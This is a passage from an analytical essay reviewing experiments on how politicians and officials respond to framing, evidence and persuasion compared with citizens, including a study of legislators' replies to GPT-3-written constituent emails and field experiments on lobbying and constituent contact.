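Kertzer's article also compares opinions, using twelve pairs of surveys from 1975 to 2018 that covered 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public. The correlation between the two groups' views across questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Kertzer argues that many gaps between elites and the public are due more to demographic differences, such as education and age, than to elites' expertise or power.

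Suppose, for example, that 70 percent of officials support a trade agreement, compared with 50 percent of the public. Among the public, a quarter are graduates, and support is 68 percent for graduates and 44 percent for everyone else. If 90 percent of officials are graduates, we would expect about 66 percent of them to support the agreement based on education alone. Expertise, office and any other factors would then explain only about 4 points of the 20-point gap.

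Guntermann and Lenz found a similar result in the control groups of the paired experiments, where elites' and citizens' answers correlated at 0.87 without any demographic adjustment. The topics went well beyond foreign policy.

Both results are good evidence that elites' opinions aren't completely different from those of citizens. But a high correlation only means that the two groups rank the issues similarly. Elites could still be 20 points more favourable on every question. Adjusting for education may also remove some of the effect of expertise, because graduates tend to know more about foreign policy.

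If Kertzer is right that elites respond differently mainly because of demographics, then older graduates on a survey panel should respond to persuasion roughly as officials do. This would be easy to test, because the large AI experiments already include thousands of graduates. But the test would leave out the experience of holding office, and a comparison of sitting politicians with citizens of the same age and gender suggests that demographics don't account for everything.

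### Framing and sunk costs in three parliaments

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, another study in Kertzer's set, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave standard decision-making tests to members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel in interviews, and to citizens of those countries online. They conclude that politicians are at least as prone as citizens to common choice anomalies, meaning patterns of choice that depart from consistent reasoning.

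One task was the "Asian disease" problem, a classic test of framing. People choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a risky one, and the outcomes are described either as lives saved or as deaths. The numbers are the same either way, but people choose the risky programme more often when the outcomes are described as deaths.

Another offered two economic plans, one with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent deficit, the other with 5 percent for both. The researchers randomly labelled one plan the existing policy. The table combines results from all three countries, using figures from the article's *Supporting Materials*.

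| Task | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky programme when the text described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Chose it when the text described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| **Effect of the framing** | **39 pp** | **35 pp** |
| Chose the 3 percent plan when it was existing policy | 69% | 68% |
| Chose it when it was the alternative | 34% | 40% |
| **Effect of the label** | **35 pp** | **28 pp** |

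Both treatments affected politicians slightly more than citizens, but the differences could easily be due to chance, since only 154 politicians took the framing task and 377 took the status quo task. These politicians were still susceptible, as changing a few words moved more than a third of them from one option to the other.

The best-known result is about sunk costs. Participants read about a $500 million loan programme that had returned less money than planned. The department running it wanted another $100 million and predicted that it would then recover everything. Of the politicians, 84 percent voted to continue, compared with 71 percent of the citizens. This is weak evidence that sunk costs influence politicians more, because nobody read a version without a loss. Support for continuing was also no higher in either group when the shortfall was $200 million than when it was $50 million.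 Politicians may be more willing to believe a department's forecast, or to think that government programmes deserve more time. Ideology doesn't explain the gap, since 81 percent of the politicians who were more sceptical of government intervention also voted to continue.

The sunk cost task also shows that statistical significance can mislead when the samples differ so much in size. Half the participants read that an election was a month away and reporters were asking how they would vote. This reduced support for the programme by about 5 points among politicians and about 2 among citizens. Only the effect on citizens was statistically significant, but the sample included 4,415 citizens and 382 politicians.

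In a third task, participants chose between $10 million for a community centre soon and a larger sum after two years. On average, politicians were willing to wait for $14.3 million and citizens for $14.6 million. These averages exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, about 30 percent of the politicians and half of the citizens. The politicians may have been more consistent because they reasoned more carefully, or because they paid more attention in an interview.

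Matching citizens to politicians by age and gender changed the results little, so those two traits don't explain the differences that Sheffer and colleagues found. The samples weren't fully representative of the parliaments, though. Conservatives held 54 percent of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only 22 percent of the Canadian MPs interviewed in 2015.

### A reworded question and a sustained argument

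Politicians can be as vulnerable as citizens to framing and still be harder to persuade with an argument. The two versions of the disease problem contain the same information, so knowing more about epidemics gives a politician no particular advantage. A chatbot that argues for raising the pension age mostly adds information, so knowing about pensions can help her resist it.

The replication offers some support for this. Of the 90 comparisons, 24 tested well-known psychological biases, and 5 of those (21 percent) showed a significant gap between elites and citizens before correction. Among the other 66, 27 did (41 percent), though the difference might be due to chance. Kertzer's average therefore includes treatments to which we would expect elites and citizens to respond alike. The op-ed experiment is a closer match for AI persuasion, and it seems better to start by assuming that professionals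 move half as far as the public than that they move equally far.

An AI assistant that drafts a minister's briefing also frames the options, for example by describing a policy by the jobs it saves or the jobs it fails to save, or by presenting one option as the status quo. If the effects that Sheffer and colleagues measured carried over to real briefings, this framing could sway officials about as much as it sways other people, even without an argument. But an official usually sees the same options in several documents and discusses them with colleagues who may describe them differently, which should weaken the effect.

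### Newer comparisons

In *Representative policymakers?*, Brunetti and Pourieux (2026) recruited 760 French local politicians and 655 other people for an online game in which they set a flat tax rate for a group of real citizens. Some participants learned what rate the citizens wanted. Both the politicians and the other participants took this information into account but often departed from it, and their existing beliefs about citizens' wishes explained most of the departures. Paying participants to follow the citizens' preferences made no difference.

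The politicians believed that citizens wanted lower taxes, and were more confident about this than the non-politicians were. Once Brunetti and Pourieux accounted for beliefs, only minor differences remained between the groups. This fits the explanation that professionals resisted the op-eds because they held firmer views. It also suggests that an official's certainty about a question may predict how far she would move better than her holding office does.

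*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, American foreign policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it is. An AI system could correct a mistake like this, or exploit it by telling an official what she already expects to hear about voters.

*Preferences for redistribution policies among politicians and citizens* (Olivera, Breunig and colleagues, 2025) compared MPs in seven parliaments with the citizens they represent. Misperceptions of wealth concentration were much more strongly related to support for redistribution among citizens than among politicians. The MPs were also more polarised than citizens, even within the same family of parties. This is a survey, not an experiment, so it can't show the effect of correcting those misperceptions. But if politicians' views depend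 less on such facts, a chatbot that persuades by supplying facts should have less effect on them, at least on an issue as central to party politics as redistribution.

On other questions, elites may be more sensitive than citizens to the details of a case. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (2025) describes two identical experiments on US State Department employees and ordinary Americans that randomly varied the features of a possible military conflict. The employees were more opposed than the public to attacking other democracies. An argument that relies on a detail like whether the target is a democracy might persuade diplomats more than voters.

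Bram's experiments, which included about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public, show why it is risky to rely on politicians' general statements. Politicians gave more democratic answers than the public did to abstract questions about the rights of political minorities. But the groups responded in much the same way when Bram described a specific policy that would entrench one party and varied only whether that party was the participant's own. Similarly, a legislator who says she always checks an AI system's claims may not do so when the claims favour her side.

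## Officials shown research evidence in Denmark, the United States and Brazil

Chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying facts and evidence, so their influence on officials depends partly on how officials respond to evidence. Researchers have tested how city councillors, school officials and mayors respond to evidence presented in tables, short summaries and a conference talk rather than by a chatbot. In Brazil, they also checked more than a year later whether the mayors' governments had changed policy.

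### Danish councillors and two schools

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports survey experiments on 954 Danish city councillors, 39 percent of the country's total. Two years later, the researchers gave the same survey to 1,006 citizens. Danish councils run schools, elderly care and road maintenance, and decide which services to hand to private firms.

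The councillors first said whether they preferred public bodies or private firms to provide public services. Later they saw a small table about two schools and had to say which performed better. The researchers told them the numbers were made up.

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The public school has more satisfied parents in total because it is bigger, but the private school has a higher share of satisfied parents, 84 percent compared with 77 percent (the article gives 75). Some councillors saw the numbers swapped, so that the public school had the higher share. Others saw the schools labelled "School A" and "School B". A separate group did the same exercise for road maintenance.

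When the table had neutral labels, 73 to 77 percent of the councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", those views made a large difference. The next table shows the share of correct answers that the regression results imply for people at the two ends of the attitude scale. A result is "welcome" if the better performer belongs to the sector the person prefers.

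| Better performer | Politicians, welcome | Politicians, unwelcome | Citizens, welcome | Citizens, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% | 87% | 40% |
| Public school | 92% | 42% | 90% | 25% |
| Private road contractor | 89% | 38% | 72% | 42% |
| Public road contractor | 84% | 61% | 77% | 63% |

The individual figures are rough because only about 120 people in each sample saw each version, and the bias was not statistically significant for the public road contractor or for citizens judging roads. On average, the gap between welcome and unwelcome results was about 42 points for councillors and 39 for citizens. Baekgaard and colleagues found no significant difference between the two samples, even though councillors handle this kind of information as part of their job.

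Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to support what one already believes. In this task, it may have affected how carefully councillors checked the figures. The worse school looks better at first glance because it has more satisfied parents. A councillor who likes that impression can stop there, while one who dislikes it has a reason to calculate the percentage of parents who are satisfied.

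Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would make councillors more likely to reach the right answer. They showed all the councillors results for two rehabilitation providers, covering one, three or five kinds of treatment. The same provider was ahead each time, with a success rate of about 83 percent against 75. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who welcomed the result and those who didn't grew from 28 points with one kind of treatment to 50 points with five. The gap also grew when the public provider was better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

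Most of the growth came from people who liked the answer, whose share of correct answers rose from 77 to 92 percent. The share among people who disliked it hardly changed. Extra rows made no clear difference to the citizens, but the data can't rule out that citizens and politicians responded alike.

These results are weaker evidence against an AI that persuades by presenting many facts than they first appear, because the extra rows repeated the same margin and gave the councillors more arithmetic without strengthening the case. A chatbot would do the arithmetic and state the two percentages, which leaves much less room for misreading. The task also measured whether councillors could read a table correctly, which they could do without changing their minds about private schools.

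Baekgaard and colleagues suggested that people might read evidence more fairly if they had to justify their conclusions. *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* describes a test of this idea in which Danish local politicians had to justify their judgments about schools and elderly care. The politicians were again harder to correct than the public, perhaps because people who defend positions for a living can easily justify a misreading of the evidence.

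### American officials and expert findings

Studies of American officials are more encouraging. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the country and showed them established expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops, and rent control. Some findings suited Democrats and others Republicans, but the policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

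Bergan, Amakoh, Carnahan and Hiaeshutter-Rice varied the quality of the evidence they showed to 232 elected local officials, including mayors, county commissioners and school board members. They describe the experiment in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* Each official read either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies. Conservatives tend to favour two of the policies (focused deterrence of crime and stand-your-ground laws), and liberals tend to favour the other two (cash assistance and rent control).

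Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote. For example, the strong evidence on cash assistance drew on research reviews that found no link between receiving it and working less. The weak evidence was a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised officials' support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. One point equals about 17 points on a 0–100 scale, more than twice the average shift among the policy professionals who read op-eds. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the result, because it would probably have raised support after weak evidence too.

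Ideology affected how convincing the officials found the evidence, but not in a consistent direction. Conservatives were less persuaded than liberals by the strong evidence on cash assistance. On rent control, conservatives found the weak evidence more convincing than liberals did, but both groups rated the strong evidence similarly. Ideology made little difference for the two conservative policies.

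The sample is a weakness because officials who volunteer for a survey about policy are probably more interested in research than their colleagues. The contact list came from a database of more than 15,000 local officials, and if the researchers wrote to everyone in it, fewer than 2% took part.

### Why the Danish and American results differ

The choice of topic explains at most part of the difference. The division of work between public bodies and private firms is one of the main disputes in Danish local politics, while genetically modified crops are rarely central to an American councillor's career. But stand-your-ground laws and rent control are also partisan issues, and the officials changed their views on both. The Danish bias also appeared for road maintenance, which the researchers had chosen because it was less political.

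The strength of the evidence probably matters more. An official has reason to trust a conclusion backed by many large studies, but not one backed by five rows of data about two invented clinics.

The most important difference between the studies seems to be the task. The Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion from raw numbers, and their preferences could affect how carefully they did so. The American officials read the conclusion in plain words and could only decide how much to believe it. The two studies also measured different things, so their results can both be true. An official who supports public schools may misread a table in which a private school does better, yet become a little less sure of her view when she reads a summary of what ten studies found. Researchers could test this explanation by showing some Danish councillors the percentages already worked out, but neither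 team ran a test like this.

If this explanation is right, officials should be easier to persuade with a finished summary than with data, and AI assistants mostly provide finished summaries. The two American studies also suggest a risk that officials could move either way on the same policy, depending on which studies someone chooses to show them. Lee's participants presumably read that economists doubt the benefits of rent control, since most economists do, while the strong evidence in the later experiment increased support for it.

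### Overconfidence and good news

People can move towards the evidence without giving it the right weight. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff or researchers. Few had the final say over policy, but Vivalt and Coville point out that senior decision-makers often rely on briefings from people like these.

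Participants considered programmes that aim to raise school enrolment, such as cash payments to families. They assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects, saw results from two hypothetical studies, and then assigned the probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville compared the changes with those given by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief.

People who were shown study results had two biases. They changed their views more after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones, and they paid too little attention to the studies' margins of error. Together, the biases could make someone expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the evidence justified. They also made people overconfident, with a range of plausible effects 31 percent narrower than it should have been.

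Policymakers, aid staff and researchers did not differ significantly in either bias, but they started from different beliefs. The policymakers expected larger effects from the programmes than the researchers did and were more certain about them, even though they said they knew less about the programmes. Firm opinions were the most likely reason professionals changed their views less than the public after reading op-eds, and the policymakers' certainty suggests that firm opinions don't always come from knowledge. An official may therefore resist a chatbot's arguments for reasons that have little to do with expertise, and may resist correct arguments as much as misleading ones.

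### The same bad news for officials and the public

Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, studied how officials respond to evidence that one of their programmes doesn't work. Many American states offer families a small sum, often around $50, to open a college savings account. Briscese and List tested such offers in Illinois by emailing 150,000 people. Offers of $10, $50 and $100 produced 21 new accounts in total, and emails without an offer produced none.

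They then described an earlier pilot with 7,500 recipients to 143 officials from state treasurers' offices and 1,200 American adults, and asked them to predict its results. The officials guessed that 5 percent of the people who received no offer had opened an account, and the public guessed 8 percent. The true number was one person out of 1,875. A random half of the officials and two thirds of the public then saw the results.

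Officials and citizens who saw the results changed their judgements of the programme in much the same way. Both groups lowered their forecasts for the larger trial and shifted an imaginary budget of $100,000 away from expanding the programme and towards trials of something else.

Officials and the public seemed to differ in their attitudes to policy trials in general. Officials who had seen the disappointing results rated their interest in a meeting about future research at 60 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for other officials. Of those who had seen the results, 4 percent clicked on a link to learn more about trials, compared with 11 percent of the others. The public's support for trials stayed the same, but its trust in the competence and integrity of the state treasurer's office fell.

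There is only thin evidence for Briscese and List's conclusion that disappointing results make officials less keen on experiments. Neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level, and the clicks came from roughly three people in one group and eight in the other. The same officials wanted to put more of the imaginary budget into new trials, which is hard to reconcile with being less keen on them.

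The fall in public trust is better supported, and it gives officials a motive that citizens lack for avoiding bad news. If a programme turns out to be useless, voters may blame the person who runs it. An official could accept an AI system's evidence that her programme has failed and still do nothing, because ending the programme would make the failure public.

### What mayors would give up for a research result

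The most complete evidence comes from Brazil, where voters directly elect mayors, who appoint the heads of local departments and have wide control over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with the help of the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that most Brazilian municipalities belong to.

In the first, 764 officials at the association's conferences in 2017 and 2018 answered questions privately on tablets. About half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of department. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's later test scores in their own municipality, and then had a chance to buy the result of a real study.

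Each official received 100 tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, then stated the most tickets they would give up to learn the result. The tablet drew a random price. If the price was below the official's limit, they paid it and saw the result; otherwise, they kept their tickets. Because the limit did not affect the price, nobody could gain by understating their interest.

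The officials were willing to give up an average of 45 tickets, worth about $36, or between 0.4 and 0.9 percent of a mayor's monthly salary. Only 2 percent offered nothing. Officials whose municipalities already had such a programme offered more. Officials overall offered about 9 percent more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from Colombia or Jamaica than for those from the United States.

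The price was usually zero, so 80 to 90 percent of the officials saw a result regardless of what they had offered. This let Hjort and colleagues measure how the results changed beliefs beyond just the most eager officials. On average, officials gave about 60 percent of the weight to their earlier belief and nearly 40 percent to the study when they revised their estimates. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 SD and read about a study that found 0.2 would typically have moved to about 0.32. Officials gave a second study less weight, about 26 percent.

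Officials varied widely around these averages. About 28 percent did not change their estimate, 15 percent moved away from the study's result, and 13 percent moved past it. Some of this variation is an artefact of rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 SD, so small changes were lost.

The officials took sample size into account, but too little. The Colombian study had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican one had 130. By the researchers' calculation, which rests on simplifying assumptions, the Colombian study deserved about eleven times as much weight relative to the officials' earlier beliefs. The officials gave it less than twice as much. Someone who wanted to mislead them could have done so with one small study that had a striking result.

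Hjort and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian officials gave extra weight to results that confirmed their views, the bias seen in Denmark. Nor did the officials give extra weight to good news, unlike those Vivalt and Coville studied. The difference from Denmark may be partly because early childhood programmes are probably less divisive than privatisation. The Brazilian officials also received a single number and had nothing to calculate, which fits the explanation that the Danish bias arose largely from the task.

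Mayors were willing to pay for one number, which suggests that they find research hard to get. Hjort and colleagues mention language barriers and the difficulty of academic writing. A chatbot removes most of these obstacles at almost no cost, so officials who use one may see much more research than before, though the chatbot will determine which research they see and how it is worded.

### Beliefs that changed and recommendations that didn't

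The first Brazilian experiment measured beliefs only a few minutes after the officials saw the evidence. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, followed 2,079 American state and district education officials for six weeks. The officials estimated how much charter schools (publicly funded schools that operate independently of the local district) would raise maths scores in a particular city. One group then saw other officials' forecast, a second saw researchers' estimate, a third saw the same estimate with a short explanation of the method, and a control group saw nothing. The method compared students who won a place by lottery with those who lost.

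| Information | Weight it received at once | Weight after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Researchers' estimate with explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

The explanation made no difference at first, but after six weeks the officials who had read it kept nearly three times as much of the change as those who had not. They were also more likely to mention research when explaining their views on charter schools. A chatbot can explain how a study worked whenever its user asks, so its influence might last longer than that of an unexplained figure in a memo. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment used a chatbot.

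In the follow-up survey, Nakajima asked the officials to rank education issues by how urgent they were locally, and told them that their agencies would consider the answers. Seeing the estimate with the explanation had changed officials' beliefs, but those who saw it ranked charter schools no higher than the control group did.

However, the two questions measure rather different things. An official can learn that charter schools raise maths scores and still think that a teacher shortage is her district's most pressing problem. The result shows that changing an official's belief doesn't automatically change her priorities, but it provides little evidence about what she would do if she already had to make a decision on charter schools.

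### From a briefing to a municipal policy

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured policy itself. In October and November 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors came to Brasília for a convention held every four years. The field experiment covered 1,818 of them, from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a session on raising local tax revenue and did not invite the other 937.

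The session lasted 45 minutes, including 15 minutes for questions. An experienced Brazilian presenter explained what an impact evaluation is and then described a simple policy of sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay. She showed a template and reported findings from studies, including two from Latin America. The main figure was a 12 percent increase in tax compliance. She also listed the features that made letters effective, such as stating the deadline and saying that most people pay on time. The mayors left with a printed summary.

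Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent came, whereas only 1.7 percent of voters answered a campaign's chatbot. The mayors were already at the convention, which made it easier to attend, but some never received the invitation because their contact details were out of date.

Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. They reached at least one official in 81 percent of the municipalities. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the share using them by 10.3 percentage points.

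Mayors who choose to attend probably differ from those who don't, so the researchers did not compare attenders with everyone else. They compared all the invited mayors with all the others and scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ difference in attendance

The published figures imply that the invitation raised adoption by roughly 4 percentage points, which is the better guide to the effect of inviting an official to a briefing. Dividing that by the difference in attendance, about 0.37, gives the effect of around 10 points, which is the better guide to how the briefing affects an official who comes. If the mayors who came would otherwise have used reminders at the same rate as the control group, the session persuaded about one in seven of those who would not otherwise have used them.

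The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a plausible range from about zero to 21. Adjusting for the characteristics of mayors and municipalities makes it slightly more precise but barely changes its size. The effect was about the same whether the mayor or a tax official answered the phone, which is reassuring because tax officials had not attended the session and had little reason to give the answer the researchers hoped for. Attendance made no difference to two other practices, electronic purchasing and financial rewards for paying tax, so the session doesn't seem to have made municipalities more active in general or respondents more inclined to say yes.

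It is less clear that the research findings caused the change. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have just told some mayors that reminders existed or made tax collection seem more important, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. People in the control group misjudged the effect of reminders by about 7 percentage points on average, and attending the session reduced that error by only 1.4 points. That seems a small change to explain a ten-point rise in adoption, although the mayors' beliefs may have been more accurate when they made the decision. As with the people who signed petitions after talking to a chatbot, some mayors may have needed a prompt and a template more than persuasion.

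The effect was still visible after more than a year, while AI's effect on British opinion had mostly disappeared within five to ten months. The two are hard to compare, because a tax office that has a letter and mailing list may send reminders every year out of routine, even if the mayor's conviction has faded.

### Why these mayors could act

The researchers chose the Brazilian policy partly because it was easy to adopt. A reminder letter costs little, brings in money and offends hardly anyone. The early childhood programmes in the other experiment would need staff, buildings and a budget, and nobody tested whether mayors who had learned about them went on to create them. The officials who had come to think better of the programmes did offer more tickets for advice on how to run one, but seeking advice is a much smaller commitment than funding a programme.

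The mayors also had few prior commitments that conflicted with the evidence. Reminder letters are not a party issue, and a mayor who had never sent them had probably never argued against them either. Nakajima found a similar pattern among education officials, who moved further towards the evidence if they had been less certain beforehand. A Danish councillor who has campaigned for public schools has a stronger prior commitment, as does an official whose office has paid for savings incentives for years. In the Illinois study, officials whose organisations often used such incentives seem to have been slower to accept that they didn't work.

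The source of the findings probably helped too. The mayors heard them at their own association's convention, in a session it organised with researchers from well-known universities. Officials in Nakajima's study gave 35.5 percent weight to the researchers' estimate and 24.8 percent to a forecast by their peers. Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues (2024), cited by Briscese and List, found that politicians are more willing to adopt a policy when the research comes from a source that shares their ideology. None of these experiments included an AI system as a source, so it isn't known whether officials would treat one like a university, a colleague or a lobbyist.

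Finally, a mayor could order the letters herself. The education officials also made decisions that affected several schools, but Nakajima measured only their recommendations, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the authority to act matters.

All four conditions held in Brasília, so the experiment can't show which of them were necessary. Many routine decisions also meet all four, such as setting a threshold in a tender or a default option on a form, which one official can settle in an afternoon. An AI assistant that supplied evidence for one option might well influence such decisions. Persuading a minister to drop a manifesto promise would be much harder, because she has defended it in public and would need her colleagues' agreement.

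## AI-written letters and lobbying aimed at American state legislators

The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters at their own association's convention, but most people who want to influence an official have to write to an office where staff sort the mail. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a rare direct test of AI-written messages on people in office. They emailed about 7,200 American state legislators and counted the replies.

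The emails covered gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that students wrote letters arguing for the right-wing or left-wing position on each issue. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on twelve of these letters, and it wrote 100 new ones for each position on each issue. Each legislator received a random mix of student and AI letters. The researchers sent 32,398 emails, between four and five per legislator.

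Legislators' offices replied to 17.3 percent of the students' letters and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's. The gap of about two points was statistically significant, but it varied by issue. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report virtually identical reply rates on gun control and health. On education, the AI letters had a slightly higher reply rate, which could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their rate was about four points lower. If the emails were split evenly across the six issues, the margin of error for each issue would be about two points either way, so there could still be a small gap on gun control and health.

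### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic letter, so similar reply rates would mean the AI letters were about as credible as the students'.

The two-point gap means that the AI letters got 11 percent fewer replies than the students' letters, so some offices evidently noticed a difference. Researchers have used the same method to detect racial discrimination, and *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) summarises two of those studies. In one, legislators answered 60.5 percent of requests for help with voter registration from "Jake Mueller" and 55.3 percent from "DeShawn Jackson", or 9 percent fewer. In the other, a Latino-sounding name got 12 percent fewer replies than a white-sounding one. In relative terms, the gap between GPT-3 and the students was therefore about as large as the gaps between minority and white constituents.

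A reply is also weak evidence that anyone believed the letter. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report in *The Limits of Lobbying* that when lobbyists emailed legislators about student aid, several offices sent form letters that thanked the lobbyist for sharing his views and praised education without taking a position. An office that sends such letters to everyone would reply to AI-written letters as often as to students' letters. If half of the replies to the students' letters were automatic, and the AI letters got the same number of automatic replies, the gap among the remaining replies would be about 22 percent instead of 11.

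The experiment tested whether a legislator's office treats a message from a machine as if it came from a voter. This step comes before persuasion, and the experiment did not measure whether a letter changed a legislator's opinion or vote. It had no group of legislators who received no letters, and the researchers did not track votes. A legislator whose office answers a letter politely can still vote the other way. The result therefore can't be compared with the ten-point shifts in the survey experiments.

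### How legislators spotted the fakes

After the experiment, the researchers told the legislators about its purpose, and some wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. Many of the clues were local. The letters didn't mention the town or district, and some legislators represented so few people that an unfamiliar name was enough to make them suspicious. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* (2023), a legislator from a less affluent district said that his constituents "write like they talk", whereas the AI letters were too formal. GPT-3 also made mistakes, such as introducing the author of one letter as Rebecca Johnson, a single father.

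It is harder to tell from style alone whether a person or an AI wrote a letter. Brookings and The New Republic both print the openings of the same two letters about guns, one by a student and one by GPT-3, but they attribute them in opposite ways. At least one of them mixed up the letters, even though the correct answers were available.

A current model would make few of GPT-3's mistakes. It could also mention the local school or a closed bridge, and imitate the way people in the district write. A repeat of the experiment would therefore probably find a smaller gap, unless offices have become more suspicious since 2020. Suspicion may change how officials treat their mail. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study AI's effects on political attitudes and communication beyond the direct persuasive effect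 of its messages, including the effects of knowing that AI may have helped write them.

### Letters, calls and briefings that aimed at a vote

Experiments with messages written by people have gone further and measured what legislators did. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. The coalition asked its supporters to email their legislators, and its software sent the emails only to a random subset of 120 legislators. Bergan reports in The Conversation's *Contacting your legislator* that the emails raised support in critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

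It took an average of only about three emails per legislator, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of research on such campaigns. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails on one bill may be unusual.

Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and connected those who agreed to help to their legislator's office. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the treatment groups and none to those in the control group. *Call Your Legislator* reports that the calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points, with no clear difference between larger and smaller numbers of calls. In *Constituent contacts can influence how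 legislators vote* (2015), Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent and polarised issues.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, sent legislators poll results instead of letters. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, then gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

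Between 2016 and 2018, Camp and colleagues tested the effect of expertise in four experiments, in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending bills or budget items. In the first, in a Southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to others. In the other three, in a Northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators material about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

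| What legislators received | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from constituents, New Hampshire | Vote for the bill | +20 pp |
| Phone calls from constituents, Michigan | Vote for the bill | +12 pp |
| District poll results, New Mexico | Vote in line with the district | Much more likely |
| Briefing by a citizen advocate, Southern state | Cosponsoring a bill | −1.2 pp |
| Briefing by legislative staff, Southern state | Cosponsoring a bill | +4.0 pp |
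| College lobbyist's research sheet, 2016 | Tweet of support | −1.4 pp |
| College lobbyist's research sheet, 2017 | Tweet of support | −0.9 pp |
| Trade association's email, 2018 | Tweet of support | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had an effect distinguishable from zero. The first three estimates were precise enough to make a benefit of more than about three points unlikely. The advocate's null result is especially surprising because he knew many of the legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

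Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information works when it comes from a nonpartisan staffer, but their data support this only weakly. In the raw figures, legislators briefed by the staffer cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. Part of the gap arose because the staffer happened to cover two popular bills more often than the others. Adjusting for this reduces the effect from 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect might be zero. The best support comes from an experiment a year earlier, in which briefings by the same staffer raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

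### Why voters' messages worked and lobbyists' didn't

The best explanation is that the messages contained different kinds of information. A legislator can learn what voters want from constituents' calls and what a policy would do from a lobbyist's research sheet. The Michigan callers had instructions to give their name and urge support for the bill, so most probably offered little argument. A legislator could respond because she learned that some voters cared about bullying policy, without changing her own view of it.

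An experiment by Yan (2020), which Camp and colleagues cite, compared the two sources more directly. A phone call from an interest group's employee did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

The outcomes also differed. Legislators have to vote when a bill reaches the floor, but they can easily ignore a request to tweet. In the first two Northern experiments, fewer than 4 percent of legislators in either group tweeted their support. The control groups received the same request without the research sheet, so these experiments tested only whether adding the sheet made legislators more likely to tweet. In the last experiment, the lobbyist did not contact the control group, and still nobody in either group tweeted.

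Lobbying can change what legislators tweet, though. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff out to dinner. The personal relationship seems to have mattered more than the information.

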